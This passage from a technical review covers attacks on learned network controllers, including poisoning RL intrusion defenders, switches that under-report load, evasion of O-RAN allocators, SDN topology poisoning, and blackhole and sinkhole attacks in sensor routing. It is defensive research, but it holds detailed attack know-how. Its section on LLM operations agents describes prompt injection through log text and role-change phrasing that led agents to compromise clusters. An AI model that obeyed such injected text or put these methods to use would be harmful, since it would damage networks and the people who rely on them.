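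Chen and colleagues also tested the retrained Orca on a sequence that an agent had designed for the original Orca. They do not report training a new agent against the retrained version, which may have lost the old weakness but gained new ones. Repeating the search after every change, as Hè and colleagues did with their guard, would show whether the change had improved the worst case or only changed which conditions cause it.

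## Simulated attacks that falsify measurements and rewards

In most of the automated searches, the controller received accurate measurements of a hostile network. An attacker can also leave the network unchanged and falsify the reports that reach the controller. Researchers have simulated or emulated such attacks on controllers that isolate infected machines, balance load or allocate radio capacity, and on language models that operate computer systems. The damage depended more on which reports the attacker falsified than on how much they falsified. Researchers tested few of the defences against an attacker who knew how they worked.

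### Poisoning a controller that learns to stop intruders

In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) trained RL agents to stop an intruder from spreading through an SDN. They built a network of 32 nodes and 48 links in Mininet, a network emulator. The intruder starts on three nodes and has to take over every node on the way to a critical server. The agent's state has one bit for each node (compromised or not) and one for each link (on or off). At each step the agent can isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the server, or do nothing. It loses reward when the intruder gains nodes and when its own actions cut nodes off from the server.

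The researchers trained agents with two algorithms, DDQN and A3C. DDQN estimates Q-values with a neural network and uses a second network to avoid overestimating them. A3C learns a policy directly. With correct data, the DDQN agent kept 21 of the 32 nodes uncompromised and connected to the server, and the A3C agent kept 20.

In one attack, Han and colleagues reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards in the training data. They chose the rewards whose reversal most increased the agent's prediction error. This delayed training, sometimes considerably, but the agent still learned the best actions.

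A likely reason is that a large prediction error need not change which action ranks highest. If an attacker reverses 5% of every action's rewards, each average reward shrinks to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 of its true value, and the order stays the same. To make a good action look worse than one that earns nothing, the attacker has to reverse more than half of that action's rewards. An attacker who can reverse 5% of all rewards can do this if the action makes up less than 10% of the training data. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an attacker who targets one rare action, an attack closer to the consistent falsification that Huang and Zhu analysed.

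Falsifying the state did far more damage. At every training step, the attacker could report one healthy node as compromised and one compromised node as healthy. It chose them by changing the status of each node in turn, calculating the value the agent would then assign to its currently preferred action, and keeping the change of each kind that lowered this value most. The average number of nodes saved fell from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C.

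This attacker needs full access to the model during training and the ability to falsify the status of any node. Han and colleagues consider this unrealistic, so they also tested weaker attackers. When the attacker could falsely report only two particular nodes as compromised and two others as healthy, the defending agents still saved fewer than half as many nodes as without an attack. Attackers without access to the model trained their own agents and used those to choose the false reports. They did only slightly less damage, even when their agents used the other algorithm. Keeping the model secret therefore gave little protection, although these attackers knew the whole topology.

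As a defence, the researchers raised the reward by 5% whenever the agent had deliberately chosen an action and earned a positive reward. This made a DDQN agent much less vulnerable to an attacker who had access to the model but whose choice of nodes was fixed. They called the result preliminary and left testing against attackers who know about the defence to later work.

The defence worked poorly in a larger network, with 100 nodes and 172 links, which Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) used in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*. The attacker could see only 34 or 51 of the nodes and had no access to the model, so it trained a substitute on the visible part. In the most powerful attack, which could falsify up to four readings per step, chosen from ten nodes, the intruder reached the server in almost every run.

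The same agents coped well with accidental errors. Their detection system missed 10% of compromised nodes throughout the experiments, and the researchers found that missing as many as 25% made no obvious difference. Accidental errors seldom hide the node that matters most at that moment, which is the one the attacker looks for. A controller that tolerates noisy sensors may therefore still fail when an attacker falsifies the readings of a few of them.

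The 2019 paper proposed a defence called inversion, which reverses the attacker's search. The defender searches all the nodes for the changes of status that would most raise the rating of its preferred action, then trains on the corrected state. Against the most powerful attack, the intruder took the server in less than 30% of runs on average, down from almost 100% without inversion. The defence worked whether the defender assumed too few false readings, too many or the right number. With no attack, the defender usually still learned the best actions. Training is much slower, however, because the defender has to search the whole network for every training example.

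Inversion assumes the attacker wants the agent's preferred action to look bad. An attacker who knew this could try to make a harmful action look good, and the correction might reinforce the mistake. In the 2018 experiments, steering an agent towards a particular bad action worked less well than steering it away from the best one, but those agents did not use inversion. Han and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew of the new defence.

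### Two algorithms under the same kind of poisoning

Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen (2023), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks*, examined whether the choice of algorithm matters. They used a network of the same size as the 2018 one and made the intruder an RL agent too. One side used DDQN and the other used NEC2DQN, which first relies on a memory of past successes and later switches to a neural network. The attacker had full access to the defender's model and training data.

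Borchjes and colleagues ran sets of ten games with a limit of 50,000 or 500,000 turns. Poisoning reduced the DDQN defender's wins from 3 to 1 in the shorter games and from 5 to 1 in the longer ones. The NEC2DQN defender won 6 of the shorter games and 3 of the longer ones, both with and without poisoning. They concluded that NEC2DQN is more resilient than DDQN.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. DDQN's total wins fell from 8 of 20 to 2 of 20, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 15. Each algorithm also defended against the other, so the smaller effect on NEC2DQN could mean that DDQN is a weaker attacker. A set of still shorter games does not strengthen the evidence, because the paper lists the same ten game lengths for both defenders under attack. The researchers did not test a defence.

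### A switch that under-reports its load

An attacker can benefit from false measurements without access to a model, even when the controller is not a learned one. *Misreporting Attacks Against Load Balancers in Software-Defined Networking* (Burke, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) attacks a simple hand-written rule. Each switch in a group reports its load once per second, and the controller sends all new traffic to the switch with the lowest reported load until the next reports arrive.

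Suppose four switches have loads of 6, 8, 5 and 9 units. New traffic should go to the third. If the fourth reports 0 instead of 9, it receives all the new traffic for the next second, although it is already the busiest. Whoever controls it can then read or drop that traffic.

An attacker who lies every time will be easy to notice, so Burke and colleagues worked out how often a switch has to lie. Let N be the number of switches and M the share of rounds in which the compromised switch lies. In each of those rounds, it reports a load chosen at random from the lowest fraction p of the loads it has seen before. The other N − 1 switches all report higher loads with a probability of about (1 − p)^(N−1). In honest rounds, the switch has the usual chance of 1/N. Its expected share of the traffic is

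M (1 − p)^(N−1) + (1 − M) / N

With ten switches, the fair share is 10%. To get a 30% share by reporting zero load, the switch has to lie in 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22%, of rounds. More natural-looking reports require it to lie more often. If it reports loads from the lowest 1% of those it has seen, it has to lie in 25% of rounds. With loads from the lowest 10%, this rises to 70%, because another switch will often report less.

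Burke and colleagues ran the attack for five minutes at a time on ten emulated switches with a widely used SDN controller, aiming to draw 30% of the load to the switch that falsely reported zero. That switch received 31 to 32% of the load when traffic flows lasted about one second, but only 22 to 23% when they lasted about 25 seconds. A likely reason is that long flows are still present when the switch next reports its true load, so it looks busy and is rarely chosen in those rounds. Its share is then close to the proportion of rounds in which it falsely reported zero. Averaging each report with earlier ones made little difference.

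The attacker only had to control one switch and falsify its reports. Existing detectors were of limited use. Some compare the reports from both ends of a link, but here the far end was a server that did not report to the controller. Two others look for unusual changes in one switch's reports, and they missed most of the false reports even when the switch sent them in about 60% of rounds. An attacker who knows these two detectors' thresholds can also keep every report within the normal range.

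Statistical tests that compare the suspect's reports with those of the other switches did better, but one of them, when using one minute of data, took about five minutes to raise an alarm, after the attack had ended. The attacker did not adapt to these tests. Burke and colleagues suggest checking the reports against those from switches further upstream, but they did not build such a system.

### What learning adds to misreporting

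A learned load balancer that receives the same reports has the same weakness, and if it keeps learning in service, false reports can also corrupt its reward. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the utilization that the chosen switch reports afterwards. Sending traffic to an uncompromised switch brings that switch to 60% utilization, for a reward of 0.4. Sending it to the compromised switch brings that switch to 90%, but it reports 20%. The reward is then 0.8 instead of 0.1, so the balancer learns to prefer the compromised switch.

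Like other effects of poisoning, this preference can outlast the attack. If the switch starts to report honestly, the entry in a Q-table that counts only immediate rewards takes two more trials to fall from 0.8 to below 0.4 with a learning rate of 0.5, and 85 trials with a learning rate of 0.01. If the operator has frozen the table, the entry never falls. The hand-written rule based on the latest reports recovers as soon as one honest report arrives.

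In principle, a learned balancer could also become harder to deceive, for example by learning that a switch's reported load should rise after it receives traffic. It could learn this only from unfalsified data or labelled attacks. Burke and colleagues tested only hand-written rules, so their experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

### Sharing out radio capacity

Mobile networks are also separating control from forwarding. In an open radio access network (O-RAN), a central controller runs applications, often from different vendors, that manage the base stations. Some of these applications use RL, and their inputs include signal measurements that phones report.

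In *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024), Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues attacked a trained model that divides radio capacity among broadband, sensors and low-latency uses such as vehicle control. They simulated a network with four base stations and 40 users. Their evasion attack changes the model's inputs in small steps, each in the direction that most disturbs its output, and keeps every input within 0.01 of its true value.

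The paper reports losses of up to 40% in user data rate and 77.74% in packet delivery. The 40% applies to the low-latency service, whose rate fell from 0.05 to 0.03 megabits per second. Because these rates are given to only one significant digit, the actual loss could be anywhere between about 22% and 55%. The broadband rate, which is reported more precisely, fell 30%, from 3.39 to 2.36 megabits per second.

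"Packet delivery" in this paper is the share of attempts to allocate radio capacity that succeed. It fell from 82.58% to 22.26% under attack. The researchers obtained 77.74% by subtracting 22.26 from 100, so that figure includes the 17.42% of attempts that failed without any attack. The attack itself still reduced the success rate by about 60 percentage points, or 73% of its original value. A simpler attack that changed the inputs in a single step left the success rate at 82.01%, so the exact choice of false values matters a great deal.

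The attacker needs detailed knowledge of the model and a way to alter its inputs. Ergu and colleagues argue that compromised phones, fake phones or jamming could make the necessary changes. In the experiments, however, a program edited the inputs directly, including some that a phone does not control alone, such as the length of a base station's queue. The results therefore show how much damage an attacker with this access can do, but not how close an outsider with a radio could come to causing it.

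*Efficient Adversarial Attacks Against DRL-Based Resource Allocation in Intelligent O-RAN for V2X* (Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a longer study, applied the same attack to communication between vehicles. The attack increased the delay of the low-latency service by up to 2.5 milliseconds, or 150%. The researchers proposed several countermeasures, including training on false inputs and checking a vehicle's reported position by radio, but tested none. Neither study tested a hand-written allocator with the same false inputs, so they cannot show whether the learned one is more fragile.

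### Choosing which base station serves each phone

Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing O-RAN Security*, did test a defence. They attacked an RL-trained GNN that assigns phones to base stations, using five simulated layouts of 6 stations and 50 phones. Their main measure was coverage, the data rate that only the worst-served 5% of users fall below. Without an attack, the GNN's coverage was 54% higher than when every phone connected to the station with the strongest signal.

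The attacker tries to crowd as many phones as possible onto a few stations. If a station can carry 100 megabits per second and serves ten phones equally, each gets 10. If false measurements draw in ten more phones, each gets 5, while a neighbouring station has spare capacity. In the experiments, coverage fell but the network's total capacity hardly changed, so an operator who watches only total capacity could miss the attack.

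Balakrishnan and colleagues compared attackers with different levels of access:

| What the attacker can change | Size of the change | Loss of coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs inside the application | About 6% of each input's range | 48% |
| The signal strength every phone measures, with access to the model | 9 decibels | About 13% |
| The same, with a substitute model | 9 decibels | About 10% |
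| The signal strength 10 of the 50 phones measure, with access to the model | 20 decibels | 15% |
| The same for 20 phones | 20 decibels | 22% |

The decibel figures compare the disturbance with the receiver's own noise. Every 3 decibels doubles the power, so 9 decibels is about eight times the noise and 20 decibels is 100 times. Encryption and protected hardware can block the attack in the first row, but not interference with the radio signal. But the attacks on signal strength were also simulated, and they assumed that the attacker could make a separate change for each phone and station. A real transmitter would affect all nearby phones at once.

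The researchers tested two defences. Adversarial training continued the model's training on measurements falsified by the attack. Regularized training added a penalty whenever the worst permitted falsification would make another action look better than the model's usual choice. Both recovered about 15% in coverage when the attacker could alter every phone's measurements. At 21 decibels, regularized training still helped, but adversarial training was no better than no defence.

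Balakrishnan and colleagues repeated the attacks on the retrained models, including the one with full access to the model. That attacker can take the defence into account because it uses the retrained weights to choose the false measurements. This is a harder test than those in the studies of SDN intruders. As with REGUARD, however, the researchers used the same attack method to build and test the defences.

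The comparison with the simple rule is less convincing. The study tested the rule only against random noise, but tested the GNN against false measurements designed to mislead it. An attacker could also exploit the rule by making one station look strongest to as many phones as possible. The 48% loss took the GNN's coverage below the rule's, but only because the rule had correct measurements. The study therefore shows that the GNN can lose its advantage under attack, but not that the rule is safer.

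### Language-model agents and the text in logs

Operators have begun to test agents, built on large language models, that read a network's records (telemetry) and then take actions such as changing a configuration. Telemetry includes logs as well as numerical measurements, and logs often contain text that outsiders wrote. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives the example of a web request, where the sender chooses the requested name and the text that identifies the sender's software, and an accurate log records both word for word.

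A language model may treat such text as an instruction, which is known as indirect prompt injection. The attacker may then need only permission to send a request, the lowest level of access in Meier and colleagues' scheme, and doesn't have to compromise a switch or forge a report.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which requests of this kind planted misleading telemetry. Agents managing computing clusters then took actions that compromised the clusters. A filter that uses the known structure of telemetry blocked the attacks without reducing the agents' normal performance.

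A filter can reject anything other than a number in a byte-count field, but a free-text field can legitimately contain almost anything. The filter's usefulness will depend on whether attackers who know its rules can still use those fields.

Instructions to the model offer weaker protection. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests whether hostile text in operational records leads network agents to choose unsafe actions, such as changing a configuration without approval or revealing sensitive details of the topology. The attacker must control some of the text the agent reads. Reminders and warnings in the agent's instructions reduced unsafe choices but did not eliminate them.

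*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) found something similar for models that help security staff read logs. The attacker again needed only to get text into the logs. Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions failed when the model had to classify log entries, but text that gave it a different role or a misleading context worked. The model was most vulnerable when writing summaries, and none of the four defences stopped every attack. All 48 test conditions used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so the success rates may not apply to current models.

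Radio networks could face the same problem. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of O-RAN, describes a proposed group of agents that detect threats from network measurements and logs, select a response and carry it out once a human approves. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) argues for letting language models control such networks, but warns that one injected log entry could cause an agent to misallocate bandwidth. It considers the approach too vulnerable for real use without provable limits on what the agent can do.

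Human approval of an agent's actions helps only if the approver can check the evidence. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of network-operations agents, warns that a summary is unsafe to act on if nobody can trace it to particular log lines and times. An approver who can't trace it may be relying on the same false text that misled the agent.

A fixed check on actions can refuse any configuration change that lacks a valid approval, however persuasive the log entry that prompted it, so it does not have to recognize hostile text. The check is less useful when the agent is normally allowed to take the action. If an agent may reroute traffic around failed links, and a false report lists a working link as failed, the check will allow the change unless it has independent evidence about the link.

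## Experiments that give the controller a false map

Learned traffic-engineering controllers such as HARP cope well with failed and added links when those changes are reported accurately. An attacker could exploit this adaptability through topology poisoning, which makes a link appear or disappear on the controller's map without changing the network itself. Researchers have demonstrated topology poisoning on many SDN controllers since 2015, but in those demonstrations ordinary routing software acted on the false map, not a learned model.

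### How a controller discovers links

An SDN controller finds the links between its switches by sending probes. To learn where port 2 of switch A leads, it sends A a small packet with an instruction to forward it through port 2. The packet arrives at port 1 of switch B. B returns it to the controller, together with the number of the port where it arrived, and the controller records a link from port 2 of A to port 1 of B. The controller repeats this for every port, every few seconds or more often, so that the map keeps up with changes. (In many sensor networks, nodes report their own neighbours, which is even easier to falsify.)

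The controller knows where each probe started and which switch returned it, but not what happened in between. It assumes that the probe crossed exactly one link. Chen, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Software-Defined Networking Link Discovery with Dynamic Randomization*, distinguish four ways in which this can lead to a false map:

- Spoofing: a malicious computer or switch makes up a probe, or the report of its arrival, and the controller records the wrong switch at one end of a link.
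- Replay: an old but genuine probe turns up at a different switch, and the controller records a link between two switches that have none.
- Relay: a compromised switch passes a genuine probe on instead of returning it, and the controller mistakes a more distant switch for the neighbour.
- Hostile flow rules: a malicious application or second controller has installed rules that carry the probe past the first switch. The controller makes the same mistake as with a relay, although every switch is working correctly.

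Cryptographic signatures on the probes prevent some forgeries, and signatures that change over time also prevent replays. *sOFTDP* (2017), which proposes a more secure discovery protocol, points out that neither kind helps against a relay, because the relayed probe is genuine.

### One false link

Suppose five switches, numbered 1 to 5, form a row, and traffic between each pair takes the shortest path. An attacker controls one computer attached to switch 1 and another attached to switch 5, and relays probes between them. The controller then records a direct link from switch 1 to switch 5.

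With the false link, the path from 1 to 5 appears to shrink from four links to one, and the paths from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 5 appear to shrink from three to two. Three of the ten pairs therefore send their traffic through the attacker's computers, which can read, alter or drop it.

*Poisoning Network Visibility in Software-Defined Networks* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated such attacks in an emulator and on a small hardware testbed. All eight controllers the researchers examined were vulnerable. In one experiment, the controller recalculated its shortest routes after a false link appeared, and the researchers could read the traffic that took the new route.

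Some controllers switch off redundant links to stop packets from circulating in loops. In another of Hong and colleagues' experiments, a false link made a real one look redundant. The controller shut down the real link, and the users behind it lost network access.

Hong and colleagues' defence, TopoGuard, records whether each port leads to a computer or a switch. It raises an alarm if a port that has carried a computer's ordinary traffic then returns a probe. They acknowledge that this check can miss a computer that only passes packets on and sends none of its own.

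### Marionette

*Manipulating OpenFlow Link Discovery Packet Forwarding for Topology Poisoning* (Chen, La Porta and colleagues, 2024) presents Marionette, an attack that uses hostile flow rules. The attacker must control an application that runs on the controller, or one controller in a cluster, but does not need to compromise a computer or switch in the network. The application needs permission to read the map and to read and write forwarding rules, as many routing applications do. In the clusters the researchers tested, even a backup controller with no direct connection to the switches could get its rules installed, because the other controllers accepted its updates without checking them.

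An attacker with this much access could use rules that redirect traffic directly, but according to Chen and colleagues, existing tools easily detect such rules. If the attacker instead gives an uncompromised controller a false map, the controller itself chooses the route the attacker wants.

Marionette keeps the number of links at each switch unchanged to avoid suspicion. In the researchers' example, five switches form a ring in the order A, C, B, E, D. Traffic from A to E takes the two links through D. Marionette makes the controller record C between A and D instead of between A and B, so the ring appears to run A, B, E, D, C. Every switch still has two links and every port still has one. The path from A to E through B now appears to have two links, and the path through D appears to have three, so the controller sends the traffic through B. On the real network, packets from A to B have to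 pass through C, where the attacker can read them, although C is not on the route the controller chose.

Chen and colleagues ran this example on emulated networks with five open-source controllers: Floodlight, OpenDaylight, ONOS, Ryu and POX. It worked on all five, and on clusters of OpenDaylight and ONOS controllers. They also analysed discovery protocols and found nine fully vulnerable and a tenth, sOFTDP, partly vulnerable. OpenDaylight's maintainers acknowledged the flaw.

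For larger networks, an RL program searches for a false map. It receives a reward of 1 if the map sends enough traffic flows through a chosen switch and is similar enough to the real one, and −1 otherwise. In a network of 36 switches and 48 links, the chosen switch originally carried 52 of 120 flows. The program found a map that raised the number to 84 by changing about four links. In a 42-node backbone network, it found a map that steered 17 of 51 flows away from a monitoring point. The researchers calculated these results from the maps and did not carry out the attacks on networks of this size.

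They also assessed existing defences:

| Defence | What it checks | Why Marionette escapes it, according to its developers |
|---|---|---|
| TopoGuard | Whether a computer takes part in link discovery | No computer does |
| Port checks | Whether any port has more than one link | Every port keeps one |
| Sphinx and SPV | Whether switch data or test packets agree with the map | Both trust the controllers and their applications |
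| VeriFlow and FlowChecker | Whether new rules conflict with those that route traffic | They do not monitor the rules that return probes |
| Delay checks | Whether a link is suspiciously slow | An extra switch adds little delay |
| PicoSDN | What caused each event in the network's logs | It does not connect forwarding rules with changes to the map |

Most of these verdicts come from analysing how the defences work rather than running them. Chen and colleagues examined PicoSDN in more detail, but its published code lacks the part that builds its graph of causes, so they built a piece of the graph by hand. This analysis is convincing for tools that ignore the relevant rules by design, but weaker for delay checks, which might still work on a network with steady delays.

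### Randomized discovery

Marionette can misdirect probes because they have fixed, recognizable fields that a forwarding rule can match. In September 2026, the Marionette researchers and a new co-author published a defence, ChameleonDisc, that fills each probe's address and type fields with random values, which change every round. The controller sends the probes, so it can record each one's source port in a private table instead of in the probe, where it is ordinarily stored. The next switch has no rule for such a packet and returns it to the controller, as it would any unknown packet. The controller then looks up the source port in its table.

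Chen and colleagues combine three kinds of probe:

1. Decoys are ordinary probes that an attacker can recognize. By default, the controller sends them every five seconds.
2. Randomized probes go out on the same schedule. If they indicate a change, the controller repeats the test until it has three consistent results.
3. Camouflaged probes look like a new computer asking for another computer's address. The controller sends them only to check a reported change, which gives attackers few examples to study.

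If the decoy, the randomized probes and the camouflaged probes all agree, the controller accepts the change. If only the decoy disagrees, the controller uses the result of the other two and looks for the source of the attack. If the randomized and camouflaged probes disagree with each other, it relies on the camouflaged ones and raises an alarm.

An attacker could try to guess the random values. If a switch holds 100 hostile rules, each matching one of the 65,260 values available for the packet's type, the chance of a match in one round is 100 / 65,260, or about 0.15%. Three matches in a row would take an average of 278 million rounds, or 44 years at five seconds each. A single match would take only 54 minutes on average, so the protection depends heavily on requiring three in a row. The 44-year figure is for a single port. An attacker who could place 100 rules on every switch in a network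 with 250 such ports, and did not care which link became false, would wait about two months on average. The camouflaged probe would still have to confirm the result.

ChameleonDisc defeated all four classes of attack on an emulated ring of five switches. It also identified the true links when a compromised switch relayed every unknown packet, an attack that defeated the decoys and the randomized probes but not the camouflaged probes. Chen and colleagues launched 100 relay attacks on an emulated network with 50 switches and 252 links. The controller converged on the correct map after a median of 4.1 seconds and at most 7.2 seconds.

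These checks also slow the response to real failures. When a link failed, the controller typically received a report within 0.01 seconds but took 4.5 seconds to accept it, because it had to wait for probes that never returned. It accepted a new link in 1.4 seconds. Unless the switches have backup routes, traffic on a failed link may be lost during the wait.

The extra processor load from ChameleonDisc is uncertain. In one test on the 252-link network, it raised the controller's average use of a processor core from 33.6% to 46.6%, but a separate measurement on the same network found an increase of only 2.6 percentage points. On the 120-switch network, the increase was 23 points. Memory use hardly changed. Lengthening the interval between probes from 3 to 15 seconds on the 120-switch network cut average processor use from 105% to 78% of a core, but increased the median detection time from 4.3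 to 11.8 seconds.

Chen and colleagues tested ChameleonDisc only in emulation. It assumes that the lead controller has not been compromised, but Marionette's attacker could control that controller too. The randomized probes require switches to send unknown packets to the controller, so networks that install all their rules in advance have to rely on the camouflaged probes and some manual configuration.

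The camouflaged probes work only if the attacker does not interfere with ordinary traffic. Chen and colleagues argue that interference would disrupt the network and expose the attacker. This is plausible for a busy switch with many computers attached. But a compromised switch with no computers of its own could pass on everything it receives, including the camouflaged probes, with little visible disruption, much like the piece of cable that Hong and colleagues describe.

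*Lightweight yet Accurate* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) detects false links by examining traffic instead of probes. If a false link carries its traffic over the network's real links, its load rises and falls with theirs. The method measures this correlation for each suspicious link and collects data until it can classify the link with enough confidence. Accuracy, precision and recall all exceeded 98.8% in noisy experiments. However, the method needs traffic on the false link, so some of that traffic may reach the attacker before the link is detected. False alarms could also be a problem where attacks are rare. If one new link in 1,000 were false and 1% of genuine new links triggered an alarm, there would be about ten false alarms for every real attack.

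### What a false link could do to a learned controller

All of this evidence concerns SDN controllers in general. Apparently no one has published an experiment that falsifies link discovery and measures how a GNN-based or other learned routing controller responds. Published work has instead used learning to carry out the attack, as in Marionette, or to help repair the damage. *Topology Poisoning Attack in SDN-Enabled Vehicular Edge Network* (2020), for example, poisoned the maps of four mainstream controllers and proposed an RL scheme to help the network recover.

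A false map would probably mislead a learned controller. For example, Geminet, the controller of Liu and colleagues, uses ordinary software to calculate its model's inputs from the map, and these inputs do not show whether a link is real.

Suppose a controller has to send 12 units of traffic over two separate routes, each with a capacity of 10. The best split is 6 and 6, for a maximum link utilization (MLU) of 60%. A false link then appears to create a third route with a capacity of 10, but traffic sent on it travels over the same links as the second route. A controller that adapts perfectly to this map puts 4 units on each route and calculates an MLU of 40%. In reality, the second route carries 8 units, so the MLU is 80%. A controller that ignored the new link would have stayed at 60%.

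An exact optimizer given the same false map would make the same mistake, so this weakness does not come from learning. Controllers such as Geminet and HARP split traffic only over tunnels that other software has computed, so a false link can attract traffic only after that software has built a tunnel across it.

A GNN could add its own weakness, because message passing spreads errors. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, notes that a single well-chosen change to a graph can alter a prediction far from the change. A false link could therefore change the routes of traffic that never uses it. *Single-Edge Node Injection Threats to GNN-Based Security Monitoring in Industrial Graph Systems* (Liang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied a related threat to GNNs that look for anomalies in industrial networks, but those models do not choose routes.

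The experiment that comes closest to testing a false network map is a simulation in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks based Spatial Resource Management* (Ghasemi, Zeraatkar and colleagues, 2023). It attacked a GNN that controls how pairs of radios direct their signals. The attacker knew the radio channels but not the model, and altered the nodes or edges of the graph the GNN received. The most effective attack reduced total communication quality, a weighted sum of data rates, by 95%, so a GNN controller can fail badly when its graph is false. But an edge in that graph represents interference between two pairs of radios, not a link that carries traffic, so the figure can't be used to predict the damage from a false link in an SDN.

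Defences for GNNs in other fields may not transfer well either. The survey describes one that learns a corrected graph, assuming that false edges disturb properties of real graphs, but Marionette deliberately preserves one such property, the number of links at each switch. Another defence gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes. In a computer network, a link between a large central router and a small one at the edge is normal, so giving it less weight could make the controller's decisions worse even when nobody is attacking.

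## Simulated sensor networks with dishonest or failing nodes

Nodes in a sensor network usually accept the position a neighbour reports and rely on that neighbour to forward their packets, so a compromised node can report a false position to attract traffic and then discard the packets it receives.

The evidence on learned routing with dishonest nodes comes mainly from simulations. Simulated nodes that learn which neighbours forward packets can route around attackers that drop every packet, even when half the nodes are attackers. But these attackers follow fixed scripts, and a more careful attacker could probably stay on the route.

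### RPL and its attackers

RPL, the Routing Protocol for Low-Power and Lossy Networks, is the standard routing protocol for these devices. It arranges the nodes in a tree-like structure under a root, which usually connects them to the internet. Dey and Ghosh (2024), in *iTRPL*, describe how a node joins:

1. Nodes already in the network broadcast their rank, a number that grows with distance from the root. The root has rank 1.
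2. The new node picks the neighbour with the best rank as its parent and asks to join.
3. The parent confirms. The new node works out its own rank by adding an amount for the link to its parent's rank.

Suppose a node can hear A, which has rank 3, and B, whose true rank is 5. If B advertises rank 2, the node chooses B, and so may every other node within range, which makes this a sinkhole attack. A node that drops everything it receives is a blackhole. In selective forwarding, it drops only some packets, such as those from certain neighbours, and in an on-off attack it alternates between dropping packets and forwarding them normally. Authentication does not stop these attacks, because a compromised node still holds valid keys.

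Ordinary RPL can be slow to react to a blackhole. A common way to rate a link is by the average number of transmissions a packet needs to cross it, which is 2 if half the packets arrive. A blackhole can acknowledge every packet and then discard it, so its link looks perfect.

### Learning from what neighbours forward

Hajar, Kalutarage and Al-Kadri (2023), in *RRP*, designed a routing protocol for medical sensors in which each node keeps a Q-value for each neighbour. The node sends all its packets to one neighbour for a second, observes how that neighbour behaves, and applies the usual Q-learning update with a reward based on trust:

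Q(j) ← (1 − α) Q(j) + α [−(1 − T_j) + γ V_j]

Here T_j is the node's trust in neighbour j, from 0 to 1, and V_j is the best Q-value that j advertises for its onward routes. The reward is never positive, so a longer route collects more penalties and the node prefers short, reliable ones.

In this example α and γ are both 0.5, as in the experiments. For simplicity, trust is the share of packets that the neighbour forwarded when the node last used it. Neighbour A forwards 90% and advertises −0.2, so its value settles at −0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.2. Neighbour B is an attacker and advertises 0, the best value an ordinary relay can advertise. B also forwards 90% at first, so its value is −0.1 and it gets the traffic, but it then starts dropping every packet.

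| Update | What B last did with packets | Reward | New value of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Forwarded 90% | −0.1 | −0.10 | B |
| 1 | Dropped all | −1 | −0.55 | A |
| 2 | Dropped all (no new packets) | −1 | −0.78 | A |
| 3 | Dropped all (no new packets) | −1 | −0.89 | A |
| 4 | Dropped all (no new packets) | −1 | −0.94 | B, as a random trial |
| 5 | Forwarded 90% | −0.1 | −0.52 | A |
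| 6 | Forwarded 90% (no new packets) | −0.1 | −0.31 | A |
| 7 | Forwarded 90% (no new packets) | −0.1 | −0.21 | A |
| 8 | Forwarded 90% (no new packets) | −0.1 | −0.15 | B |

When B drops everything, it loses its traffic after one second. But if it behaves well for one second during a random trial, it regains the traffic four updates later. A trust score therefore needs to take into account a longer history than this one does.

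B can also avoid being dropped by keeping its steady packet loss below 20%. If it loses a share d of the packets, its value settles at −d, which is then higher than A's −0.2. B can therefore discard almost twice as many packets as A indefinitely. If B advertised −0.2 like A, its limit would be 10%, so the false advertisement raises the limit by ten percentage points.

Forged acknowledgements are worse, because if the node judges B only by B's own acknowledgements, it gives B a reward of 0 even when B drops every packet. B's value then rises from −0.10 to −0.05 and on towards 0. To detect this, the node has to overhear B's onward transmissions or get confirmation from the destination, and both use energy.

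*Adaptive Localization-Free Secure Routing Protocol for Underwater Sensor Networks* relies on the destination to counter sinkholes, which attract packets by reporting a false depth. Relays cannot detect this directly, but the destination can detect that fewer packets are arriving from certain sources. It then raises the probability that other nodes also forward packets from those sources. This gets packets around the attacker without identifying it, but requires extra transmissions.

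### A hospital ward with up to 32 attackers

Hajar and colleagues tested RRP on a simulated field-hospital ward of 50 by 10 metres with 64 sensors, each with a radio range of 5 metres. Between 1 and 32 of the nodes were attackers. Each run lasted 500 seconds, with the first 50 for training, and they repeated every experiment 30 times. They compared RRP with QRT, an earlier protocol that also combines Q-learning with trust scores.

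RRP delivered about 90% to 97% of packets against on-off attackers. A longer study, *3R* (Hajar, Kalutarage and Al-Kadri, 2023), found similar results for RRP's successor, also called 3R. It also tested sinkholes that exaggerated their Q-values by 25 to 100%, where 100% means advertising a Q-value of 0. 3R's delivery rate remained stable, while QRT's fell below 50% with 32 attackers.

Unlike the simple example, both protocols use a trust score that takes past behaviour into account, with extra weight on recent misbehaviour. If a neighbour's trust falls below 0.5 twice, the node treats the time between the two falls as the length of an attack cycle. Until trust recovers to 0.85, the node uses the neighbour's average trust over the last cycle whenever this is lower than the current score, so a brief spell of good behaviour no longer restores the attacker's trust. However, an attacker that keeps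 its trust above 0.5 never triggers this check, and the experiments used regular attack cycles of 10 to 40 seconds.

Some of the remaining losses come from learning itself, because the nodes choose a neighbour at random 10% of the time. When half the nodes are attackers, about 5% of choices therefore lead to an attacker. A typical three-hop route has two relays, so about 10% of packets are lost if the attackers drop everything. Hajar and colleagues also attribute the slight fall in RRP's delivery rate under blackhole attacks to random exploration. In the later study, exploring 6% of the time worked better, and favouring neighbours with higher Q-values during exploration worked better still.

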